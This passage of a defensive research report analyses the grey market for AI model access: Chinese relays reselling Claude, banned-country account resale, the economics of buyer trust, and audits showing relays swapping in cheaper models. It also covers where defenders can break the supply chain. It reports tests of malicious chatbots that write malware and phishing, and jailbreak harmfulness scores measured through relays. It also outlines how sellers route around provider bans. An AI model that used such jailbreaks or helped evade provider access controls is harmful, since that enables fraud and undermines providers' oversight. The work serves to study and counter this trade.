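| Claude tokens from relays in China | Usually one yuan per dollar's worth, sometimes less | About 14%, lowest about 10% | Qian, May 2026 |
| Claude tokens from Poison Claude | 5 to 15 cents per dollar's worth | 5–15% | The seller's website, as Okta reported in mid-2026 |
| Access to leading models on dark-web markets | Up to 97% off | As little as 3% | Google's analysts, as Long reported in September 2026 |
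| Claude accounts resold in Russia | Above the official price | Over 100% | Izvestia, November 2026 |
| Malicious chatbot service | A few dozen dollars for basic membership, thousands for the most elaborate systems | No official price to compare | Rapid7, June 2026 |

The Russian row shows that illicit access isn't always cheaper than official access. Izvestia's *Код вне доступа* (2026) reports that Russians overpay for Claude accounts that may not work at all. These buyers are paying to get around a ban on their country, so sellers don't need to undercut an official price that Russians can't get. The bottom row has no percentage because nobody sells an official version of such a chatbot. Rapid7 warns that takedowns, fraud and name changes make these prices very unstable.

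A relay's discount can shrink considerably depending on which official price it is measured against. Relays compare themselves with the pay-per-use rate, although flat-rate plans are cheaper for heavy users. Using the pay-per-use rate is fair for a customer in China who cannot easily subscribe, but it overstates the discount for one in California.

The other is how long the access lasts. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude plans cost up to $200 a month, so a 97% discount would bring one down to $6. If the provider closes the account after a week, the buyer needs just over four accounts a month and pays roughly $26. Long reports that some sellers promise to replace a banned account for free. Their prices are closer to the true cost. Anyone tracking prices should record such guarantees, because a seller under pressure may drop the guarantee and keep the price the same.

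### The $2.3 billion estimate

The largest figure in circulation comes from *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), published in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti on 10 November. According to its headline, buyers of "grey access" to Claude brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026) explains that Vedomosti took Anthropic's reported revenue of $33.24 billion for January to September 2026 and assumed that grey buyers supplied 5 to 7% of it, which gives $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

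The percentage comes from Anthropic's own *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. It is broader than the headline suggests, because it covers customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or its commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That would include a spammer in the US with an ordinary account. Lenta.ru reports that the signs of abuse Anthropic described include unauthorised resale and accounts run from Russia, China and Iran, which is presumably why Vedomosti read the whole sum as grey access.

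In other ways the figure is too narrow. It leaves out violators Anthropic has not caught and all other providers. Accounts that ran on free credits barely count, however many tokens they used, because they brought in no revenue. Use of a stolen key probably doesn't count either, because the bill goes to a customer who broke no rule. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the size of the grey market.

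The prices in the table are another reason to doubt that relays supplied most of the money. Suppose they did, and that they charged the usual one yuan per dollar of tokens at the official price. To pay Anthropic $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion without losing money, they would have needed at least that much from their customers. Those customers would have been buying tokens with an official price of roughly $12 billion to $17 billion, between a third and a half of Anthropic's entire revenue for the period. Income from selling logs or substituting cheaper models would lower that figure, but it would have to lower it a great deal to make it plausible. More likely, much of the 5 to 7% came from customers who paid close to the normal price and broke another rule, such as companies in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

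Russian buyers can account for only a small part of the roughly $200 million a month that the violators in Anthropic's filing brought in. Vedomosti's *Серый доступ к зарубежным ИИ-моделям оценили в 100–150 млн рублей в месяц* (2026) put grey access to foreign models at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, or between $1 million and $2 million. Lenta.ru describes this as access through Chinese proxies. The Vedomosti figure measures what customers pay resellers and the filing's figure measures what a provider receives, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter.

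### What a provider gains and loses by acting

Whatever the exact make-up of this revenue, the filing shows that a provider can earn a lot from customers its own rules would require it to cut off. Anthropic records revenue as it delivers the service, so it keeps what a violator pays up to the day it acts against them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company widened its detection and enforcement in August and September, expects the violators' share to shrink, and warned investors that this could reduce revenue and slow growth.

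A defender who asks a provider for help should therefore find out how the accounts were paid for. Accounts funded with farmed credits or stolen cards use the provider's computing power and bring in little or no money, so the provider's interests match the defender's. A reseller who pays full price per token breaks the provider's terms but is otherwise a good customer. Split subscriptions fall in between, because the provider collects its fee but has to serve far more use than it would expect from one person.

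Anthropic has less financial incentive to ignore violators than the $2.3 billion figure suggests. That figure is revenue, not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. When demand exceeds the computing capacity it has arranged in advance, it has to buy more at higher short-term prices, so dropping some customers also saves money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If violators made up 7% of third-quarter revenue and all of them left, it would lose about $1.2 billion a quarter, less than 25% of that increase. A provider with slower growth would find it harder to give up this revenue.

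Anthropic's planned share sale may also push it towards enforcement, since investors dislike revenue that could disappear. Experts cited by Lenta.ru think the sale probably explains the stricter checks. The company has restricted paying users too. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic may have restricted 90% of its active users in Russia.

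None of these numbers measures how much of the grey trade remains. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, but this total covers violations of every kind, and one persistent merchant can lose thousands of accounts. Changes in the 5 to 7% figure are also hard to interpret. Anthropic expects it to fall as enforcement works, but better detection could raise it by finding violators the company had previously missed. Customers who return through replacement accounts also drop out of the figure until Anthropic identifies them again.

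## Testing what buyers receive and why they trust sellers

A customer who pays a relay for Claude and gets a cheaper model has almost no remedy. To sue, the customer would have to find the operator, but individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays identified in *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit led by the German research centre CISPA. The customer may not notice the switch, because the relay controls the model name shown with each answer. Buyers of stolen accounts and malicious chatbots are in much the same position. People buy anyway, and defenders who know why buyers trust sellers may be able to undermine that trust.

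### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described what this kind of ignorance does to a market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and keep their cars. That lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) gives a version in which trade stops completely. Quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An owner will accept any price above q, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5q, so every item would sell if buyers could see its quality. When they can't, a price of p attracts only owners whose items have a quality below p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, and buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. Since that is less than p at any price, nobody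 trades.

Whether relays face the same fate depends heavily on what their accounts cost. Take some invented numbers. A bundle of genuine Claude tokens is worth 15 yuan to a buyer, a weak model's tokens are worth 3 yuan, and an honest relay pays 10 yuan for its supply. If a share h of relays are honest, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most:

15h + 3(1 − h)

This reaches 10 yuan only if at least 58% of relays are honest. Below that, honest relays lose money on every sale and leave. But if honest relays use farmed credits that cost them 4 yuan, they can survive with as few as 9% of relays being honest. Cheap supply therefore makes the trade much harder to destroy through distrust.

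Herley and Florêncio used the lemons argument to explain why criminals in open chat channels sold stolen card numbers so cheaply. Many of the sellers were "rippers", cheats who take the money and deliver nothing. Suppose a card number costs $3.50, a working one yields $35, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If rippers make up a share r of the sellers:

35(1 − r) − 3.50 = 3.50

The answer is r = 0.8, so four out of five card numbers on sale would be worthless. Herley and Florêncio call the resulting loss a tax on every transaction. The 80% is only an illustration, because it rests on assumptions such as banks stopping 90% of the fraud. None of the studies they drew on recorded a completed sale.

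Criminals with reliable partners can avoid this tax by dealing privately. Herley and Florêncio concluded that the open channels were mostly left to newcomers, people with goods they couldn't use themselves, and cheats. Relay customers can protect themselves in a similar way with much less effort, by topping up a small amount and staying if the service works. Because they need the service every day, a relay also has a reason to keep them happy. That may be part of why the relay trade has grown so large even though its sellers are hard to hold to account.

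### How sellers earn trust

Forum administrators have long tried to keep cheats from driving everyone else away. For *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (2007), Franklin, Paxson and colleagues collected 13 million messages from public chat channels over seven months of 2006. Administrators there gave a "verified" mark to participants who had shown they were trustworthy. Many members dealt only with verified people or made unverified ones deliver first. But the mark was easy to earn, because administrators gave it to anyone who handed out good stolen card data for free.

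A web forum can keep a fuller history of each member, so established sellers have something to lose by cheating. Researchers can also study these records, as Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) did for six forums in *An analysis of underground forums*. Trend Micro's *Your Word Is Your Bond* describes forum ranks based on a member's account age, activity, reputation and ability to put up money to cover disputes. Forums also arbitrate disputes and offer escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

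A long history is still no guarantee. Of the malicious chatbot sellers that Lin and colleagues studied, WormGPT's had the longest record on a forum, going back to January 2021. Yet WormGPT's seller was one of the three who took the researchers' money and sent nothing. (They may have paid after the service closed, but its site was still up in June 2024.)

Escrow works best when the buyer can check the goods immediately, which is often impossible with AI accounts. Okta found a seller asking $40 in cryptocurrency for an account with an AI video service. The seller supplied a username and password and falsely promised that the account would become a paid membership when its trial ended. An escrow agent who checked only that the login worked would have released the money long before the buyer discovered the lie. The forum BreachForums had banned this seller, who then did business elsewhere.

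Another answer is the vouch copy, a free sample that a seller gives to a forum member in return for a detailed review. *Understanding and Analyzing Appraisal Systems in the Underground Marketplaces* (Li and Liao, 2024) found 56,229 such reviews by 18,701 reviewers in 17 million posts from eight criminal marketplaces. Some forums have official reviewer groups. These check how long applicants have been members, how much they have posted and whether anyone has reported them for fraud, and some ask for a trial review. The group then assigns reviewers to products at random, so the seller can't pick a friend.

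Most sellers choose their own reviewers, though, and some cheat. Li and Liao found fraud complaints against 22 reviewers. One reviewer had praised a friend's tablet computers without receiving one. Other supposed reviewers were sellers using second accounts or members of groups that posted praise to push an advertisement up the page. Leaked private messages from one forum show sellers telling reviewers what to write and one reviewer leaving a bad rating to extort a free copy.

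The figure of 22 out of 18,701 may understate the problem because it includes only the reviewers whom somebody caught and reported. The leaked messages are also a small sample, with just 26 conversations about reviews.

A more basic weakness of vouch copies is that the seller of a service can change it after the review. A reviewer who tests malware has the same file that later buyers will get, but a relay can give a reviewer the genuine model and switch everyone to a cheaper one a month later.

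Relays rely more on replacement guarantees and public uptime rankings. A promise to replace banned accounts helps with a failure the buyer can see, but it is worthless once the seller is gone, and four of the 17 relays in the CISPA audit had closed by the time the researchers wrote it up. Uptime rankings record how reliably a relay answers, regardless of which model answers. They may even reward cheating, because when a provider bans a relay's accounts, an honest relay goes offline and drops in the ranking, while a dishonest one can send requests to a cheaper model and appear to be running perfectly.

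### What malicious chatbots delivered

In 2023 Lin and colleagues sent 31 malicious requests, three times each, to every malicious chatbot service they had obtained. They checked whether the code compiled, whether the phishing emails were easy to read and whether the phishing pages opened in a browser. EscapeGPT gave code that compiled in 67% of its answers to coding requests, compared with 5% for XXXGPT. Paying more didn't help much. The rate was 22% for BadGPT, one of the more expensive services, and 57% for the much cheaper Evil-GPT.

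Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known vulnerabilities in one piece of call-centre software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked.

The phishing emails were also unimpressive. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written without modern chatbots. Participants could not see the senders' addresses, which people often use to spot a fake. These results are three years old, and a service built on a current model would almost certainly do better.

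Comparing these tests with customers' reviews gives a rare check on whether forum reputations reflect quality. Of the four services with consistently good feedback, three (DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT) were among the four best at producing code that compiled, so the reviews were somewhat informative. The fourth, FreedomGPT, produced code that compiled only 21% of the time, and none of its phishing pages worked.

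None of the sales pages in the study carried a fraud report, even for the three services that were never delivered. Users were complaining about two of them, WormGPT and FraudGPT, elsewhere on the forums, but a buyer who read only the advertisement and the replies below it would have missed those complaints.

Lin and colleagues also investigated which models the services ran on. Two of the nine services came as source code that named the model, and for others the model was identifiable from their web traffic or hosting page. For the remaining three, they trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models to recognise each model's style. In testing, 87% of its identifications were correct. However, it could only choose among those six, so it would have misidentified a service that used any other model.

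### What relays delivered

The CISPA researchers found 17 relays, used in 187 papers, by looking for research code that sent requests to an unofficial address while naming an official model. Between September and December 2025, they tested three of the relays in depth, calling them A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, which gave 24 combinations of relay and model to compare with the official versions. The three were popular and easy to reach, so they may not represent the thousands of smaller relays.

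Gemini-2.5-flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's official service and about 37% through the relays. Its score on a legal test was also at least 40 percentage points lower through the relays. The researchers' other evidence suggests that model substitution did not cause these drops, although they look like a clear case of it.

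That evidence comes from fingerprinting. A program named LLMmap sends a model a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into numbers, and matches the model to the known one whose answers are closest. At all three relays, the model offered as Gemini-2.5-flash matched the genuine one.

The researchers suspect that the relays served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited. Google's model can work through a problem before answering, which uses more tokens and so costs more. Switching off reasoning would save money and ruin performance on hard questions without changing the style that the fingerprint detects. A hidden instruction or a limit on conversation length could also hurt performance.

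The three relays also had nearly identical results on the medical questions, where each agreed with Google's own answers between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. Three relays cheating independently would be unlikely to score so close together. They might have shared a supplier or a faulty default setting in the same gateway software, or something in the test might have affected all three equally. The cache test that Sun and colleagues designed could check for a shared supplier.

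Fingerprinting did find mismatches elsewhere. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one on sale. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it. The 11 mismatches are a mixed group:

| Model on sale | Closest match | Relays | What the buyer seems to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E | A much smaller model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | A small open-weight model |
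| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | A much smaller model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H | The same family without the reasoning |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | A larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | A larger model |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E | A newer model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Another version |

Only the first four rows, covering six of the 24 combinations, look like relays substituting a cheaper model. A relay has no obvious reason to deliver GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so some of the other five mismatches may be fingerprinting errors or careless routing. The 46% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often relays swap in a cheaper model.

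Even the GPT-5 row is puzzling. GLM-4-9B is a small model that anyone can download, and it should do far worse than GPT-5 on competition mathematics, yet the two relays' scores fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The match was also poor, because the relays' answers were further from GLM-4-9B than the genuine GPT-5's were from its own reference. The relays may have used a stronger model that the program had no record of. A mismatch is better evidence that something is wrong than of which model the relay is running.

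The researchers checked the method by setting up six services, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that error rate, 24 honest combinations would produce about one false alarm, so chance can't explain the 11 it flagged. But this check was easier than testing real services, because the researchers knew that LLMmap could recognise every model in it.

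They also used Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. It doesn't need a list of suspected models, but it was less sensitive, missing 19% of the substitutions. Like fingerprinting, it cannot prove that a relay is honest, because the relay can change models after passing.

Ordinary customers would struggle to catch some of these swaps on their own, and someone using a relay for easy questions could go months without noticing. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. The gap became obvious only on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

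Higher prices did not seem to bring better service either. The audit found no significant relationship between a relay's price relative to the official one and how much accuracy its customers lost. It concludes that more expensive relays are not more faithful, but with only 24 combinations from three relays, it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Relays could be less useful to criminals than the official service. The audit tested several known jailbreaks and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The most effective jailbreak against Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the relays. A model that is worse at answering medical questions may also be worse at answering dangerous ones. But a few relay answers were slightly more harmful than the official ones.

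Accuracy tests don't check for tampering or theft. A relay can deliver the right model and still copy its customers' logs or, as the bait experiment showed, steal from them. Auditors who call a relay faithful should therefore state that they tested only its answers.

### Making buyers distrust sellers

If trust keeps the trade going, a defender might try to destroy it. In 2007, Franklin and colleagues sketched two ways of doing this that would be cheaper than tracing and arresting people. In a Sybil attack, the defender creates many fake sellers, gets them verified, takes buyers' money and delivers nothing. In a slander attack, the defender makes false complaints against honest sellers until they lose their verified status. Either way, buyers can no longer tell which sellers are honest, so they stop paying a premium to buy from them. Franklin and colleagues called this a preliminary exploration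 that relied on oversimplifications.

Herley and Florêncio give an example in which sellers obtain stolen card numbers for $1.00 each and sell them for $1.25 to buyers who make $1.50 from each. If a defender doubles the number on offer by adding worthless ones, the average value to buyers falls to $0.75. Trade should then stop, because that is less than a genuine seller's cost.

They then pointed out the flaw in the proposed attack, which is that criminals already cheat each other constantly. The cheats were doing the same thing for free, and people were still using the channels, so adding a few more might not change much.

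The proposal looks even weaker against relays. Many of them get their accounts so cheaply that they can stay in business even when distrust is high. A fake relay would also start with no customers, while the busiest real ones already have many. To take business from those, the defender would first have to run a good service for some time, which would mean supplying the access it was trying to stop.

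The legal and ethical problems are more serious. A company that took buyers' money and deliberately delivered nothing would be committing fraud, and many of its victims would be students and programmers. False complaints could be defamatory, and if they came to light, buyers would have good reason to ignore the defender's true warnings afterwards.

Even honest test purchases need some care because they give sellers money. Lin and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and agreed rules with its legal adviser. They always asked for a free sample before paying, and they did not try to identify sellers. An investigator who wants to identify a seller can't simply adopt those rules, and should get legal advice before buying anything.

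Publishing accurate audits avoids the worst of these problems, but it can help the better sellers. When the CISPA researchers combined four kinds of evidence, only four of the 24 combinations showed no warning signs, and three of those belonged to relay E. The audit also gives the relays' names, so a reader looking for cheap access could use it as a shopping guide.

Audits of relays could leave an AI provider worse off. When a relay secretly answers with a small open-weight model, the request never reaches the provider. If an audit leads the customer to switch to an honest relay, all of their requests reach the provider through pooled accounts, possibly paid for with free credits or a stolen card. Similarly, a criminal who pays for a malicious chatbot and gets nothing is less dangerous than a criminal who finds a seller that delivers.

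Accusations will also sometimes be wrong. Suppose an auditor fingerprints 100 relays, of which 25 substitute models, with the error rates from the CISPA team's own test. The auditor would correctly accuse about 24 and wrongly accuse about two, so roughly one accusation in twelve would be false. Repeating the test at another time and checking the result with a different method before publishing any names would reduce this risk.

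Warnings about risks that every relay shares are less likely to send customers to a competing relay. Every operator can read the customer's code and prompts, and even one that passed an audit last week can start substituting models today. Choosing a relay with better reviews removes neither risk. Such warnings will probably work best on people with a lot to lose, such as companies with confidential code, while a student saving money on homework may not care who reads it.

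Academic researchers are another promising audience. Of the 187 papers that used relays, 116 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals or conferences, and their results may describe a different model from the one they name. The audit recommends that conferences tell reviewers to question unverified services. It also suggests that AI providers offer academic discounts or let colleagues in permitted countries run the experiments. These measures would give researchers a reason to stop using relays and an alternative, without requiring anyone to work out which relays are honest.

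Herley and Florêncio argue that security experts draw people into cybercrime when they exaggerate how much money it makes. Alarmed coverage of a powerful criminal chatbot could likewise advertise it for free. Accurately reporting that three sellers took investigators' money and sent nothing is more discouraging to would-be criminals. It would mainly put off beginners, since experienced criminals are more likely to have suppliers they already trust. Franklin and colleagues thought that pushing a market to become more closed would still be useful, because newcomers would find it harder to start.

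The CISPA audit doesn't show that exposure reduces sales. Four of the 17 relays closed, but the researchers had deliberately not contacted any of them and don't claim that the audit caused the closures. They did see sellers elsewhere respond to buyers' worries about substitution. Some relays now display "model verification passed" badges on their price lists, and independent websites offer to test whether a relay is serving the right model. A badge that a relay awards itself is very weak evidence. The testing sites may be more useful to buyers, although a relay that recognised their questions could send only those to the genuine model. If the tests work, they help honest relays prove that they serve the right model, which strengthens the market.

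A defender could test whether naming bad relays helps by auditing a group of relays and publishing the results for a random half. The defender could then make regular test purchases from both halves and use the order numbers on the receipts to track sales. If orders rose at the unnamed relays by about as much as they fell at the named ones, the warning would only have moved customers from one relay to another.

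## Choosing which link in the chain to attack

A relay needs accounts, phone numbers, cards, software, servers, somewhere to advertise and a way to get paid. A defender can rarely attack all of these at once, and losing some of them barely inconveniences a seller. The usual method for choosing among them comes from the research behind the spam precedent. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) followed spam-advertised shops from the link in the email to the bank that took the money, and compared what would happen if a defender broke the chain at each point.

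### From the spam message to the bank

The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from anti-spam companies, and the rest from spam-sending malware that they ran under controlled conditions. Their software visited the advertised sites, recorded who had registered each domain name and who hosted the site, and grouped pages that looked alike. They focused on drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. The 69,002 domain names used to sell these goods belonged to just 45 affiliate programmes, the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission.

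The team then tried to buy something from each major programme. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 settled, meaning that money changed hands. Each order used a different prepaid Visa card, and the card's issuer provided records showing which acquiring bank had handled the payment. The 76 authorised orders went through only 13 banks. Shops in the same programme nearly always used the same bank, so the team could assign a bank to tens of thousands of sites from a few dozen orders.

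Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That percentage is a share of spam volume, so a programme that sent a lot of spam counts heavily even if few people bought from it. It covers only the three types of goods, because the researchers left out pornography and gambling.

### How much of the market depends on a few suppliers

Levchenko and colleagues presented their results as a cumulative curve for each link. To draw one, a defender lists the suppliers of a resource from largest to smallest and adds up their market shares. If s₁ is the largest supplier's share, s₂ the next largest, and so on, the height of the curve after k suppliers is:

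C(k) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The curve shows the share of the market that would lose the resource, at least for a while, if the top k suppliers all acted. For banking, it rose from over 60% with one bank to over 95% with three. Domain names were less concentrated, although a single Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) accounted for almost 40%. Hosting was more spread out, with one Romanian company running just over 10% of the web servers.

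*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found a much flatter distribution among internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. The largest network hosted 8% of the servers, the top two 14% and the top ten 42%, with the rest spread across more than 4,400 other networks. Even if ten hosting companies agreed to act, more than half of the servers would be unaffected.

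Counting different things can produce very different curves. In the spam study, more than 80 registrars served only one affiliate programme each, which makes the market look fragmented. The concentration appeared only when the researchers weighted each domain by the amount of spam advertising it. Someone drawing a curve for relays should likewise weight them by customers or traffic, because thousands of the relay servers that Team Cymru counted may have hardly any users.

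Backup suppliers also matter. Levchenko and colleagues counted a shop with servers at three hosting companies as blocked only when all three had acted. Likewise, a relay that accepts both Alipay and cryptocurrency should count as blocked only when both payment routes are closed.

### What it costs to replace a supplier

A steep curve shows how many suppliers would have to act, but sellers may simply move to others. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged an intervention by the harm it would do to the sellers' business:

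harm = replacement cost + revenue lost while replacing the resource

The defender then compares this harm with the cost of the intervention. The researchers couldn't put precise numbers on these quantities, but they thought the differences between links were large enough to show which one to attack.

A spammer could very quickly replace a domain name, registrar, hosting provider or hijacked computer. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and spammers could choose from roughly 900 accredited registrars. Hosting from providers that tolerated complaints started at about $30 a month. Hijacked computers, which could relay a site's traffic, cost around $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia.

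Banks were different because few would knowingly take such merchants. Opening an account directly with a bank took days or weeks of checks. Even intermediaries that specialised in risky merchants needed at least five days and held back part of the merchant's money in case of problems.

The researchers kept placing orders for four months to see whether the programmes changed banks. Many kept the same bank, and most of those that moved went to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, which the researchers took as a sign that there were few alternatives. But the three programmes that moved to it during those months, RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, accounted for almost 59% of the spam volume in the study. The study doesn't establish why they moved or how long it took, so a shortage of willing banks is better evidence that losing a bank would cause a programme delay and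 expense than that it would block the programme permanently.

An intervention also has to take effect faster than the seller can recover. Pressing foreign banks to drop merchants might take longer than the merchants needed to open new accounts. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks instead refuse their cardholders' payments to a list of foreign banks. A few test purchases could keep that list up to date, and the refusals could start before a shop had found a replacement bank. This design is useful for any link, however well pressure on payments worked in practice.

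### Criminals who depend on other criminals

Spam shops were one case of a wider pattern. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) surveyed research on many kinds of internet crime and divided the criminal businesses into profit centres and support centres. Profit centres bring in money from outside the underground, for example by selling fake drugs or stealing from bank accounts. Support centres sell other criminals what they need, such as hijacked computers, fake accounts or people who solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

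In the AI trade, a relay is a profit centre, and the merchants who supply its accounts, phone numbers and cards are support centres. The term "support centre" fits imperfectly, because Thomas and colleagues reserve it for services with no credible honest use, and plenty of people have good reasons to buy a prepaid card. An attack on a support centre usually works by raising the price of its product. This will put a relay out of business only if the relay can neither absorb the increase nor pass it on to customers.

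Specialisation makes sellers vulnerable because they depend on suppliers they don't control, but it also helps them recover. The operators of MegaD, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), restored it to its original operation within a month of a takedown. Thomas and colleagues point out that markets for hijacked computers let botnet operators buy replacements for the machines they lose.

Their survey gives other recovery times. After Twitter disabled several million fake accounts that merchants had in stock, the merchants were selling new ones within two weeks. In 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a hosting company that some of the largest botnets used for their control servers. Spam fell by more than 35%, and spammers took five months to move to other providers.

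McColo was an exception to the rule that hosting is easy to replace, because several botnets had placed a critical part of their operations with that one company. Before dismissing any link in the chain, a defender should therefore check whether many operations depend on a single supplier there. In the AI trade, that supplier could be a wholesaler that provides the accounts for many relays' pools.

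Thomas and colleagues thought payment connected the underground more closely than any other resource, but they declined to recommend one kind of intervention over the others because offenders adapt to all of them. They also warned against relying on asking prices, and that warning applies to any estimate of replacement cost based on advertisements.

### The links in the AI access trade

No published study has examined relays the way the spam researchers examined pill shops, so the comparison below combines direct measurements, sellers' accounts and inference. The last column shows how reliable each row is.

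| Link | Concentration | Replacement time | Who can act | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One provider controls each closed model, but the number of account merchants is unknown | Hours, if merchants have stock | Providers, cloud companies | High on who can act, low on the merchants |
| Phone numbers | Unknown | Probably hours or days | Providers, phone companies | Low |
| Cards used to pay providers | Unknown, though providers could measure it | Unknown | Card issuers, providers | Low |
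| Relay software | Very high | Almost none, because copies are public | Code-hosting sites | High |
| Hosting | Probably low | Probably hours | Hosting companies | Medium |
| Marketplaces and messengers | A few large platforms | Quick for an advertisement, slower for a reputation | Taobao, Telegram, GitHub | Medium |
| Payments from buyers | Two wallets handle much of the Chinese trade | Unknown, possibly quick | Wallet companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Medium on concentration, low on time |

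**Accounts** look like a good target in one respect: only Anthropic decides who may use Claude, so the curve for the model itself reaches 100% at the first supplier. But a relay only has to replace individual accounts, and Qian reports that suppliers can have a new relay running within hours of a ban.

Closing accounts also harms some customers who did nothing wrong. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 398,000 people appealed against the 11.4 million bans of early 2026, and that 42,000 succeeded. The number of innocent users could be higher or lower than 42,000. Many people whom Anthropic banned wrongly may never have appealed, but Chinese forum users have shared templates for appeal letters since at least August 2024, so some of the successful appeals probably came from people who had broken the rules.

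**Phone numbers** are hard to judge as a target because nobody has published current figures on where account merchants get them. Older research on Google accounts, described by Thomas and colleagues, found that 24% of the phone checks used internet phone numbers and the rest used mobile numbers from a handful of countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Those sources are concentrated enough for a provider to act on. Google raised the price of fake accounts by 30 to 40% by limiting certain carriers and free internet numbers.

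Such an increase may not matter much to a relay. A relay that sells a $100 free credit at a tenth of its face value takes in $10. In 2015, services that passed phone checks charged about 20 cents per check. If the price were still the same, even a tenfold rise would cost the relay only $1.80 more per account. The same rise would ruin a spammer who earned a few cents from each account.

**Cards used to pay providers** are another poorly measured link, but providers could measure it themselves. The first digits of a card number identify the issuer, so Anthropic could plot the share of its banned accounts linked to each issuer. If a few prepaid-card companies accounted for most of them, Anthropic could refuse their cards or ask the companies to check their customers more carefully.

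This link may also be getting weaker. 袁 found that Claude's payment page had added UnionPay, China's main card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region. This doesn't prove that cards issued in mainland China now work, but if they do, relay operators have less need for card merchants.

**Relay software** shows most clearly why concentration alone is a bad guide. Team Cymru found that nearly all confirmed relays ran one of two programs, and *Real Money, Fake Models* found that 11 of its 17 relays used One API, a free gateway program, or software derived from it. A curve for software would be as steep as the one for banks, but operators can replace the software with almost no effort because copies are public. Willison notes that One API and its main offshoot are legitimate products, so removing them would hurt honest users. Shared software is more useful for finding relays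 than for stopping them, because servers that run the same program tend to respond in recognisable ways.

**Hosting** probably has a flat curve, like the one for Ollama servers. The comparison is rough because many of those servers belong to people who exposed them by accident, while relay operators choose where to put theirs. Sellers can find hosts that ignore complaints on the messaging app Telegram. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) reports that low barriers to entry have helped make Telegram a prominent place to advertise cybercrime services.

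**Marketplaces and messengers** are more useful places to intervene. A seller can post a new advertisement in minutes, but may need months to rebuild a following and a record of satisfied customers. *A Bulletproof Business?* cites research that identified 11 signals Telegram sellers use to win trust, based on things like reputation and secure payment. A platform that deletes an established channel destroys some of these signals along with the advertisement. Deletion will do less damage to a relay whose customers already have its software settings and a prepaid balance, since they don't need to find it again.

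**Payments from buyers** partly resemble those in the spam trade, since WeChat and Alipay reach most Chinese consumers much as Visa and Mastercard reached the pill shops' Western customers. Few banks would take the spam trade's risky merchants, but the relays in the CISPA audit typically took money through individuals' accounts rather than invoicing as companies, and only one of the 17 had a valid corporate registration. An operator who loses a personal wallet account might be able to use a relative's. Nobody has measured how long that switch takes, and knowing it would do the most to settle whether the spam approach could work here.

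### An illustrative comparison of two links

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a relay takes in $1,000 a day. In one intervention, the provider closes all 200 accounts in the relay's pool. In the other, an investigator persuades a wallet company to close the account that receives customers' money, but half of the customers can still pay another way.

| | Closing the account pool | Closing the payment account |
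|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 200 × $5 = $1,000 | $200 |
| Interruption | 6 hours | 4 days |
| Lost revenue | $1,000 × 0.25 = $250 | $1,000 × 4 × 0.5 = $2,000 |
| Total harm to the relay | $1,250 | $2,200 |
| Defender's cost | $250 | $1,100 |
| Harm per dollar spent | $5 | $2 |

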